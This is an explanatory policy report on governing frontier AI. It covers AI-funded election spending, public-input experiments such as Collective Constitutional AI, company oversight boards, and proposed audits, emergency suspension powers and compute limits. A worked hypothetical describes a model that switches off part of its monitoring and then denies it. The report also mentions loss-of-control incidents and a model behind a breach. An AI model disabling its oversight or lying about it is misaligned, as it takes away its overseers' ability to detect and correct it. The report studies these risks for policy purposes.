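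The point that both sides spend is also weaker than it sounds, because frontier developers or their executives provide much of the money on both sides. White told NPR that the fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Anthropic is spending to support rules that most voters say they want, so it may well move the law closer to public opinion. But the public would then get its way partly because a company it wants to regulate agreed with it, and Anthropic could later change its position.

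Voters may not have known that an election ad had anything to do with AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One ad praised a Democrat in Utah who "fought back against MAGA", and another called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". Someone persuaded by either ad would have voted for a candidate whom an AI group had chosen, without expressing any opinion about AI.

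According to an analysis by The Intercept, Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

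## Experiments in giving the public a direct say over AI

Elections rarely let people say how an AI model should behave. Since 2023, several developers, universities and governments have asked small groups of ordinary people for their views on AI. In the developers' trials, the company always kept the final say.

### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a method called Constitutional AI. The company writes a list of principles, called a constitution, and an AI model uses them to compare possible answers. The model being trained learns to prefer the answers that fit the principles better. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, tried using principles from the public instead. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the results.

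A survey company recruited a sample of 1,002 American adults that matched the population in age, gender, income and region. The researchers screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, because a pilot without that filter had produced poor data. Only 58 percent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT in March 2023, so the filter may have excluded a large part of the public.

Participants used Polis, an online tool in which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own for others to vote on. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements. Participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything irrelevant, 275 statements remained. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because the model had no way to report anything.

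### How Polis combines opinions

If a simple majority decided which statements to include, a large group could always outvote a small one. Huang and colleagues instead used a measure called group-aware consensus, which works as follows:

1. Software places people on a map, with those who voted alike close together.
2. It divides the map into opinion groups. In this trial it found two.
3. For each statement, it estimates the share of each group that agrees.
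4. It multiplies those shares to get the statement's score.
5. The researchers take the statements with the highest scores. They stopped at 95 different ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution, which put the cutoff at 0.723.

Suppose there are 100 voters, 70 in group A and 30 in group B, and two statements:

"Admit when you are unsure": 63 of 70 and 27 of 30 agree, so 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, included
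"Never joke about religion": 70 of 70 and 15 of 30 agree, so 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.50, excluded

Of all voters, 85 percent support the second statement, but it fails because group B is split. No share can be higher than 1, so a statement can reach 0.723 only if at least 72.3 percent of each group agrees.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The formula does protect minorities, but only those that the software identifies as a group. Suppose everyone agrees with a third statement except five blind people in group B, who think it would make the model harder for them to use:

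Two groups: 1.0 × 25/30 = 0.83, included
Three groups, with those five as the third: 1.0 × 1.0 × 0 = 0, excluded

Those five might never show up as a group, because they may vote like their neighbors on everything else.

### What the public's constitution changed

About half of the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often told the model what to do than what to avoid. Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions.

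The two models were about equally capable, scoring 72.3 and 72.4 percent on a broad knowledge test. The public's model relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a social bias test. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

The public's model was 2 to 3 percentage points worse at matching Americans' answers to opinion surveys, for every political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model more often declined to give an opinion. People may not want a chatbot to share their politics.

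The study couldn't measure how closely the model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) tested this for other constitutions and found that models followed principles about what to avoid better than principles about what to do. That is a problem for the public's constitution, since more than half of its principles were about what to do.

The model based on the public's input was a research experiment, not a product, but Anthropic added one principle from the trial, on respecting disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models in 2024. Its own staff, with advice from outside experts, wrote the much longer constitution it published in January 2026.

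### OpenAI's grants and its 2025 survey

In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each to teams that would test democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. Nearly 1,000 teams applied. The winners' methods ranged from video discussions to AI-written summaries of what a group believed. Some teams found that people's opinions changed from one day to the next. In January 2024 OpenAI announced a team to turn public input into changes in its models.

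The main result so far is OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), which compared public opinion with the company's Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States, and all of them had to be able to read English. Without reading the Spec, each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 chatbot requests and explained their rankings.

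OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Spec. The participants agreed with the model about 80 percent of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 percent figure may overstate how well the Spec matches the participants' views. OpenAI had already trained the model on data about human preferences, and the agreement may be partly due to that training.

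OpenAI tried two methods of turning disagreements into proposals. In one, an AI model suggested changes to the Spec and tested whether they brought the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read the responses and suggested changes, and an AI model checked them against people's explanations. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, for example that participants would want a chatbot to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent.

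OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. The reviewers considered dangers that the survey had not asked about, such as targeted political persuasion on a large scale. That was reasonable, but participants had no chance to respond. OpenAI admits that it did not show participants the final proposals, so it can't be sure that it interpreted their views correctly. It did publish the data, so outsiders can look for proposals that it could have made but didn't.

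### Meta's forums

Meta's forums gave participants more time to think. They use Deliberative Polling, a method from Stanford University in which a sample of the population answers a questionnaire, reads briefing materials, discusses the subject in small groups, questions experts and then answers the questionnaire again. The groups don't have to agree. The result is the share of people who hold each view before and after the discussion.

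The October 2023 forum on chatbots had 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that most were willing to let chatbots use past conversations and behave like humans, as long as users knew about it. A second forum on AI followed in October 2024. Meta's *Community Forums* lists 887 participants from India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa.

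One question in 2024 was "how should AI agents provide proactive, personalized experiences for users?", according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab. The wording assumes that they should. Meta says it uses the findings to "inform product and policy decisions", which does not commit it to any specific action. Before the 2023 results came out, a Meta representative told Democracy Technologies that the company was still working out how best to bring such input into its system.

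### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a group of people, usually chosen by lottery to resemble the population, who spend several days hearing evidence and then write recommendations. Unlike the companies' surveys, it lets people discuss trade-offs and propose things nobody asked about.

Governments had used such methods for AI before 2025. Belgium's federal government held a panel of 60 randomly selected residents in early 2024, while it chaired the Council of the EU. In March 2024, Taiwan's digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and had about 450 people discuss scam advertisements, many made with AI. Participants favored requiring online platforms to verify their advertisers. That July, the legislature passed a law that does this and can make platforms pay for victims' losses. The government was already under pressure to act on scams, so the discussions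 probably influenced the details more than the decision to legislate.

The examples from 2025 and 2026 are less direct. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports on 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland who met in November 2025 and made 20 proposals. Two universities ran that assembly, and no government had promised to respond. Hannaert's *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles* (2026) describes an assembly of about 65 residents that the Brussels region convened in autumn 2026 to advise its government on responsible digital technology. AI was only part of the subject there and in an EU citizens' panel on democratic resilience that ended in November.

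Ireland may go further. In June 2026 a parliamentary committee recommended a citizens' assembly on AI and digital technology, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Earlier Irish assemblies led to referendums that legalized same-sex marriage and abortion. In France, by contrast, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 2019–20 climate assembly "without filter", then rejected or weakened many of them.

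A national assembly can't do much about a model that a company trains in another country. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Landemore (2026) therefore proposes an assembly that represents all of humanity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. Such an assembly would be harder to capture, but it could enforce its decisions only if governments gave it the power to do so. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign that began publishing proposals in 2026, aims more modestly to add citizens' deliberation to existing international talks.

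### Boards that are supposed to represent the public

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a body in their corporate structure that is meant to put the public interest ahead of profit. Neither arrangement involves asking the public what it wants. The idea is that people with no personal stake in the profits will make better decisions on the public's behalf.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Delaware law lets only shareholders sue to enforce that balance, so the people affected cannot sue on this ground unless they own shares. In a listed company, shareholders need up to $2 million worth of shares to sue.

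Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its November listing, sets out who controls the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors, currently four of seven. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors, so outside investors can't outvote the founders on those matters. This protects the founders as well as protecting the company from shareholders who want to cut spending on safety.

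The trust has a majority on the board only when it fills all four of its seats. In early October one was vacant, so the board had three directors chosen by the trust and three others. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the chief executive could break a tie. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The agreement that governs the trust was not public at that point, which is odd for a company that campaigns for transparency. Under the prospectus, employees also get a class of shares that can vote on a few matters, and the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

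OpenAI's business is also a public benefit corporation, controlled by a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation. Under the 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's safety committee can halt a release even when the model meets the company's safety thresholds, as Stokel-Walker reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). Delaware's attorney general also required directors to consider only the mission, not profit, when they make decisions about safety.

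| | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Directors it can appoint and remove | Four of seven | All |
| Financial stake in the company | None, and trustees hold no shares | 26 percent |
| Who chooses its members | The existing trustees | The existing directors |
| Power over a release | Through the directors it elects | Its safety committee can order a halt |
| Role of elected officials | No comparable agreement | Two attorneys general set conditions |

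The last row is the closest either structure comes to democratic control, because voters in California and Delaware elect their attorneys general. But the foundation's stake gives it a reason to want OpenAI to make money, and many of its directors also sit on the company's board. "It's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits," Ellen Aprill, a tax law professor, told Stokel-Walker. To reduce that conflict, the head of the safety committee, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings but can't vote.

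Neither body normally decides on releases. At OpenAI, an internal group gives advice and the chief executive or a deputy decides. According to Stokel-Walker, Anthropic's prospectus doesn't make clear who makes the final decision about a dangerous model. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official.

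Legal power may also not be enough. OpenAI's nonprofit board had the legal right to fire Sam Altman, and did so in November 2023. Employees revolted, investors pressured the company, and four days later he was back, while most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review found that the firing resulted from a breakdown in trust, not a disagreement about safety. Still, any director who considers halting a profitable release will remember what happened.

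### Whether companies can ignore the answers

The main criticism of the companies' trials is that the companies pick the questions and can ignore the answers. The record mostly supports this. OpenAI chose the requests that people judged, Meta chose the topics, and Anthropic's researchers decided which statements were relevant. No company used these trials to ask whether it should build a more powerful model, how much risk is acceptable or who should be able to stop a release. Yet many Americans tell pollsters they want the companies to slow down.

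Defenders can reply that companies have to make thousands of decisions about their models now, and that legislatures are too slow to make them. A company may have to decide this month how its chatbot should answer a question about abortion, and it will probably decide better if it has asked 1,000 people than if it has asked nobody. Even if legislatures were faster, most people wouldn't want them to write a chatbot's political opinions, and in the United States the First Amendment would probably forbid it. If companies will make these decisions either way, the trials are an improvement over not consulting the public, even if they give the public no power.

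The reply is much weaker for decisions about releasing dangerous models or using them internally. Those decisions affect people who never use the product, and legislatures can regulate them. Legislatures can also move faster than the reply suggests. Taiwan went from a public discussion to a law in about four months. Companies haven't offered even a survey on these decisions, and a survey they can set aside would be a poor substitute for legislation.

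A company could meet some of the criticism by letting an outside body choose the questions, showing participants its final proposals, and publishing a reason for each one it rejects. A law could require these steps. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, asks which questions suit an assembly. Ordinary people are well placed to say how much risk they will accept in exchange for a new medicine, but not whether a particular test measures that risk correctly. To decide how much risk to accept, they would still need test results that developers now share with no one or only with regulators.

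## Proposals for audits, licensing and powers to halt development

By December 2026, members of Congress, California legislators and the AI companies themselves had drawn up many plans for stronger control of frontier AI, none of which had yet become law. Nearly all would let outsiders see more of a developer's models. If an outsider finds something dangerous, some plans would still let the developer release the model, while others would let an official order the developer to stop.

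### The Great American AI Act draft

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Such a draft invites comments, and Newsweek reported in December that nobody had formally introduced it as a bill. Many of its 45 sections deal with subjects like schools and labor statistics. Bullock explains the parts on catastrophic risk, which work roughly like this:

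1. Developers publish safety frameworks and model cards and report critical safety incidents, much as SB 53 requires. The Commerce Department can set a minimum quality for the documents.
2. CAISI, the government's testing center, licenses independent auditors, who regularly assess whether each developer's measures against catastrophic risk are adequate. It also writes rules on auditors' conflicts of interest and can revoke their licenses.
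3. CAISI becomes a separate agency within the Commerce Department, with $100 million a year.
4. For three years, states cannot enforce laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models.

These audits would assess whether a company's safeguards were good enough as well as compliance, which is mainly what the Illinois audits check. A framework that promised only "appropriate measures" could therefore fail.

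Bullock considers this the best federal framework anyone has proposed, mainly because of an argument about expertise:

1. AI may have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two.
2. If it does, the government may have to intervene heavily.
3. Only the federal government has the resources and the constitutional role to do that well.
4. No agency can build the necessary expertise in days or months.
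5. So Congress should start building it now.

People who disagree about how dangerous today's models are can still accept this argument, because it requires only a fair chance of danger later. It also depends on the agency being willing to use its powers. Bullock acknowledges that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns, but says the legal powers would at least be ready if the administration changed its mind.

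Under the draft, CAISI could penalize a developer for failing to hire an auditor or for withholding records. It is unclear whether anyone could penalize a developer that cooperated with the audit but did nothing after the auditor found its safeguards inadequate.

The whistleblower section is also weak. It protects only employees who report violations of federal law, and state laws already protect most of them. Bullock prefers Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would also protect an employee who told the right agency about a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the company had not broken any law. Trahan's office has signaled that it might fix both problems.

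### What three years of preemption would remove

In exchange for this framework, the states would give up their power to regulate AI development. The draft defines development as what a developer does to a model before deployment, including choosing its training goals and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy. The states would keep general laws, such as those against fraud, and some rules on what happens after deployment.

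Courts would probably read the draft as displacing more than the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and would look at what a state law does in practice. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk, because in practice the ban regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law did not allow states to do. Some commentators think the draft would displace only the three states' frontier laws. Bullock would accept that trade, because federal duties on the same subjects would replace the state ones.

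A state law that forbids companies to offer children a chatbot that encourages self-harm looks like a rule about a product. It would have a good chance of surviving a legal challenge if companies could comply just by adding a filter. If they had to retrain the model, a court might decide that the state was regulating development.

Bullock expects the draft to displace several existing laws, including California's AB 2013 on training data and a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. The larger loss would come from blocking laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when the risks may be greater and harder to deny. Bullock concludes that the draft as written would do more harm than good, but wants Congress to narrow the preemption and pass the rest.

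Bullock's fear that Congress would lock in a 2026 framework "indefinitely" is overstated, because the preemption ends after three years unless Congress renews it. Three years is still a long time in this field, given that the first known model above 10^26 FLOP came out less than two years ago.

The timing creates another problem, because preemption would begin when the act became law, while the audits would have to wait for CAISI's rules. Suppose Congress passed it in July 2027, CAISI took 18 months to write the rules, and licensing auditors and completing the first audits took another year:

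Preemption: July 2027 to July 2030, or 36 months
First federal audits: January 2030
Time with neither state nor federal audits: 30 months

Congress could avoid this by displacing each state duty only when its federal counterpart took effect. If the federal agency fell behind, companies would still have to follow the state law.

### Other bills in Congress

A much stricter bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Such a ban needs a test that can identify a superintelligent system before anyone finishes building it. The obvious test is the amount of compute used in training, but existing proposals for a compute ban set limits that differ by a factor of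 a thousand.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, is closer to licensing. It would bar companies from deploying advanced AI systems unless they took part in a testing program at the Energy Department.

Any bill that Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027, lapses when the current Congress ends. This applies to the AI Whistleblower Protection Act and the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a House bill from July 2026. Sponsors can reintroduce their bills in the next Congress, when Democrats will control both houses, but the bills would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto.

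### What the developers propose

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2, 2026) argues that democratic governments, rather than any single company, should decide how fast AI develops. Its plan for the United States would give the government much more information about frontier models but would still let developers decide whether to release each one.

Once CAISI had enough staff and equipment, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before public release. CAISI would test the models and their safeguards and recommend changes, but it could not approve or block a release. The developer would publish the findings and explain how it had responded. Large developers would also hire an outside auditor every year, as in Illinois.

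The plan goes beyond the state laws on internal models. Assessors certified by CAISI would periodically examine how a company uses and monitors its internal models and how close it is to recursive self-improvement. They would report their findings to CAISI, which would help policymakers decide whether to add safeguards.

If CAISI missed a legal deadline for an evaluation, the developer could release the model without penalty. This protects companies from an agency that never finishes, but it could defeat the purpose of the evaluation when several companies release models at once. Suppose the deadline is 30 days, CAISI can test two models at a time, and each test takes 25 days. Five companies submit models on the same day:

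Day 25: two evaluations finished
Day 30: the other three models may go on sale
Day 50: two more evaluations finished
Day 75: the last evaluation finished

Three of the five models would reach the public untested. A company worried about its results might deliberately submit its model when CAISI was busy. Congress could have the testing deadline run only from when testing begins, and set a separate limit on how long a model can wait to be tested.

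OpenAI also wants developers to report critical safety incidents "involving deployed models". The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach less than six weeks later was an internal prototype, so under that wording it would have been unclear whether OpenAI had to report the breach.

OpenAI opposes a veto because it says a strong system needs several sources of expertise rather than a single gatekeeper. That is a good reason to let universities and outside testers examine models too, but it doesn't explain why a company should be free to release a model that every examiner thinks is too dangerous. OpenAI also argues that CAISI has to build its skills and credibility before it takes on more duties. This is more persuasive, since an agency that wrongly blocked a harmless model in its first year might lose political support, but it only justifies delaying a veto.

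Other executives have proposed new institutions. Dario Amodei wants an agency modeled on aviation regulators, which certify new aircraft designs before airlines can fly them and can ground planes they consider unsafe. An AI agency with the same powers would be a licensing authority. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, prefers a standards body funded by the industry. Sam Altman has suggested an international forum, which could help governments agree on limits, but each government would still have to enforce them at home.

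Microsoft published a white paper in December that, according to Newsweek, recommends legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities, government evaluation of advanced models, safeguards against misuse, better capacity to respond to incidents, and international cooperation. It also calls for safeguards on autonomous AI research to increase in stages. A legal limit would bind a company even if its executives disagreed with it, so Microsoft appears willing to accept more constraint than OpenAI on this point. How much more depends on which capabilities the law would name and who would test for them.

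### California's bills of December 7

California legislators introduced several AI bills on the first day of their new session. The most important are AB 1, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, and SB 27, by Senator Josh Becker. Attorney General Rob Bonta sponsors both.

AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would rewrite SB 53. It would add:

- a duty to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk before internal use as well as before release
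- evaluators whom the state assigns to work inside large developers
- incident reports within 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk
- a wider definition of reportable incidents, to include the kind of loss of control seen in the summer of 2026
- stronger protection for whistleblowers

These proposals come from the summary in Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). The bill would also let California's Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders, and Newsweek reports that the office could suspend a model's training, use or release. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier "kill switch" proposal in 2024 but revived the idea this September.

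AB 1 also replaces SB 53's revenue test. Any frontier developer that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development would count as large, even if it had no sales. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, adds that the bill treats recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk and lowers the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP, the same as the European Union's.

SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would regulate the pace of AI research. Developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power among research and development, serving customers, and reducing risk. Independent evaluators would check the reports. The Office of Emergency Services could limit the computing power used for research, require a minimum share for reducing risk, and make a company wait before using a new model in its own AI research.

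Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the office would review both the research limit and the waiting period every quarter. Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving laboratories, but did not name them. He also said its supporters were still working out the cost of independent evaluation.

A limit on the share of computing power has an odd effect when a company grows. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and can use 40 percent of them for research. It then triples its total:

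Before: 0.40 × 100,000 = 40,000 chips for research
After: 0.40 × 300,000 = 120,000 chips for research

It now has more chips for research than it previously had in total, without breaking the rule. The rule also favors companies with many customers. A 40 percent limit on research would not affect a developer that uses 70 percent of its chips to serve customers, but it might force a laboratory with no products to leave most of its chips idle. Mowshowitz reports that an OpenAI employee who writes as Roon thinks AB 1 seems good but has doubts about SB 27 because it uses fractional limits. In Mowshowitz's reading, SB 27 could also allow absolute limits on how fast capabilities advance, which would avoid this problem but require a reliable way to measure capability.

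Reporting computing power by purpose will be hard too. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is safety work, but it also improves the product. A company could meet its minimum for reducing risk largely by relabeling research it had already planned, unless evaluators had clear definitions.

SB 11 would impose a moratorium, according to Mowshowitz. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) lists a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI among the aims of a legislative package introduced the same day.

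No committee had voted on any of these bills by early December. White (2026), in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, expects work on them to begin in earnest on January 4, 2027. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, not Newsom, would sign or veto them. A California bill signed in 2027 normally takes effect on January 1, 2028, unless two-thirds of each house passes it as an urgency measure. The timing could matter a great deal because full recursive self-improvement could begin in 2027, according to Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsors both bills. He stresses that this is very uncertain.

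The plans compare as follows.

| Plan | Who normally decides on a release | What prompts outside action | Can an outsider block the release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | The developer | A regular audit or an incident report | No clear power to do so |
| OpenAI's blueprint | The developer | A planned public release of a top model | No |
| AB 1 | The developer | An evaluator's finding, a risk assessment or an incident | Yes, by emergency order |
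| SB 27 | The developer | A new model for AI research, or too much computing power going to research | Mainly limits internal use |
| Sanders's bill | Congress, in advance | Development of superintelligence | Yes, permanently |

### One dangerous model under four plans

Suppose each of the first four plans became law as proposed and officials did their jobs well. Larkspur, the imaginary developer with $2 billion in revenue, spends more than $100 million a year on research and is one of the five laboratories covered by SB 27.

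On January 10, Larkspur finishes training a new model. Tests show that it can break into a well-defended company network without human help. Managers decide that a filter makes this risk acceptable, and staff start using the model to design its successor. In February, an engineer discovers that the model switched off part of its monitoring and then denied it. Managers call this a harmless error and plan to release the model on April 1.

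The Great American AI Act draft would not stop the internal use. An auditor might visit in March and report to Larkspur that the filter is inadequate, but Larkspur could probably release the model anyway. If the engineer reported the February episode to CAISI and Larkspur had broken no federal law, the draft would not protect the engineer from being fired. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect the engineer if the danger were substantial and specific.

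Under OpenAI's blueprint, the engineer could report a credible concern about a severe risk to a regulator without losing the job. But Larkspur would not have to report the February episode, since it had not yet deployed the model. CAISI would test the model before April 1, find that the filter was easy to bypass and recommend holding the model back. Larkspur could publish that finding, explain why it disagreed and release the model on schedule. If an attacker then used the model to shut down a hospital, the hospital's lawyers could show the court that Larkspur had released it despite a government warning. The prospect of such a lawsuit might well make Larkspur delay the release, but Larkspur would still make that decision.

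AB 1 offers the earliest chance to stop the model for safety reasons. Larkspur would have to assess the model before staff used it, and an evaluator assigned by the state might disagree with the managers in January. The Office of Emergency Services could then suspend the internal use. If it did not, the February episode would probably give the office another chance, because Larkspur would have to report the episode within 24 hours if the new definition covered it. The office could also suspend the April release, but if it did nothing, Larkspur could go ahead.

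SB 27's waiting period would apply even if no one had noticed the danger. If it were 60 days, staff could not use the model for AI research until March 11. That would give them time to find the monitoring problem in tests before the model worked on its successor, though the bill could not guarantee that they would look for it. The limits on research would not by themselves stop Larkspur from selling access to the model on April 1.

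| | January: internal AI research | February: a report of the monitoring episode | April: public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | Goes ahead | Required if it meets the definition of an incident | Goes ahead, perhaps after a critical audit |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Goes ahead | Not required | Goes ahead, with a public warning |
| AB 1 | The state can suspend it | Probably required within 24 hours | The state can suspend it |
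| SB 27 | Has to wait | The wait might prevent the episode | Probably goes ahead |

Under each of these plans, Larkspur can go ahead with a release if the authorities don't respond, so none of them is a licensing system. Licensing would require approval first. That would protect the public better if the office was slow or afraid to act, but it would also delay every harmless model waiting in the office's queue.

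### Capture, small developers and state capacity

Critics of strict AI rules often warn of regulatory capture, in which regulated companies come to control their regulator or use its rules to keep out competitors. Mowshowitz answers that AB 1 and SB 27 meaningfully restrict only frontier laboratories, which would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. This is a good reply to the charge that the bills protect those companies from smaller rivals. Some of their employees support the bills, but employees who expect stricter rules to slow down their company are unlikely to be acting in its commercial interests.

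Capture can also make a regulator too lenient, and Mowshowitz's reply does not address that. AB 1's evaluators would be less vulnerable to this than the auditors in Illinois, because the state would assign them and the developer could not replace them with more lenient ones. But people who work inside a company every day can come to share its views. American bank supervisors place examiners inside the largest banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, David Beim, a finance professor, reviewed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's supervision at its request and found that its staff deferred too much to the banks. California could rotate the evaluators and bar them from joining a developer for a few years after they leave. Hassabis's standards body would need similar protection, because companies that paid for it voluntarily could threaten to stop. A fee set by law would remove that threat.

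The lower threshold in AB 1 could burden small developers. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second in practice and costs $2 an hour to rent. Reaching the threshold would take

10^25 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 7 million chip-hours
7 million × $2 = $14 million

A company could therefore become a frontier developer with a budget far below $100 million a year. It would face some of AB 1's duties, but not those that apply only to large developers, such as embedded evaluators. Whether this is fair depends mostly on how much work the risk assessments take. The state could reduce that work by publishing a standard set of tests for models well behind the frontier.

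Once people have downloaded a model's weights, a suspension order comes too late, because the state can make the developer remove the files from its website but not from thousands of other computers. Assessment before release therefore matters more for open-weight models than for models behind an API. However, if a more capable open model is already available, blocking another one may do little for safety and could deprive researchers of a useful tool.

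Bullock doubts that a state can run a technically demanding program for AI companies, and writes that Illinois on its best day has a small fraction of the capacity the federal government has on its worst. California is better placed. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) counts 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies there, and Mowshowitz's outline of AB 1 includes a new California Frontier AI Preparedness Center. But the state's Office of Emergency Services mostly deals with disasters like wildfires and earthquakes. It would have to hire people who can tell within hours whether a strange result in a developer's logs is a bug or an emergency, and those people can earn far more at AI companies.

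Officials need less expertise to enforce a waiting period than to decide whether to suspend a model, because they only have to check a date. Critics of SB 27 could overlook this advantage. However, the rule delays safe models as much as dangerous ones.

### Competition with China

Many opponents of stricter rules argue that delays in the United States would let Chinese developers catch up. A small delay can indeed add up when each model helps build the next. Suppose American developers are six months ahead, each generation takes four months, and a waiting period adds one month to each. After three generations:

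Without the wait: 3 × 4 = 12 months
With the wait: 3 × 5 = 15 months

If Chinese developers kept to their old pace, the American lead would shrink from six months to three. The office could shorten the wait at its quarterly review, but it would need good information about Chinese models, which a state agency is unlikely to have.

Supporters of limits can reply that a lead is worth little if the leading model escapes its developer's control or is stolen. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke in favor of SB 27, said at the bill's launch event that companies skip basic safety practices because none is willing to fall behind. A rule that binds all five leading laboratories would remove much of that pressure between them, but it would not reduce pressure from abroad.

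OpenAI hopes to reduce the foreign pressure with shared ways of measuring progress toward recursive self-improvement, so that governments can tell whether others are keeping to agreed safeguards. It also wants stronger export controls on chips. The two policies may work against each other, since China has less reason to share measurements with a country trying to slow it down. But a larger lead in chips would make a pause less risky for the United States. Because both policies are matters for the federal government, they support Bullock's view that state laws cannot be the final answer.

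### Misuse of emergency powers

An official who can suspend a model could use that power to punish a company that had criticized the governor, or to extract concessions from it. The federal order against Claude Fable 5 in June showed how hard it is for outsiders to judge such a decision when the government keeps its reasons secret. But Bullock argues from the same case that a statute with clear grounds and procedures would restrain officials more than having no statute, because they already improvise with laws that Congress wrote for other purposes.

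That is persuasive only if the statute contains real limits. The Legislature could require the office to state its grounds in writing, give the company a hearing within days and publish the order with any dangerous details removed. It could also make each order expire after two weeks unless a court extended it. The office could still respond quickly to an emergency under these limits.

Even honest officials would often have to guess. Suppose a month's suspension costs Larkspur $42 million in sales, and a release without the suspension might cause $10 billion of damage. Counting only those two costs, the suspension is worthwhile if the chance of the damage is above

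$42 million / $10 billion = 0.42 percent

No existing test can distinguish a 0.2 percent chance from a 1 percent chance. An official who suspends the model will therefore usually be unable to prove afterwards that it was dangerous, while the company can point to millions in lost sales. An official who does nothing will usually face no consequences. Unless the law specifies how strong the evidence must be, officials may be more likely to fear using their power than to abuse it.
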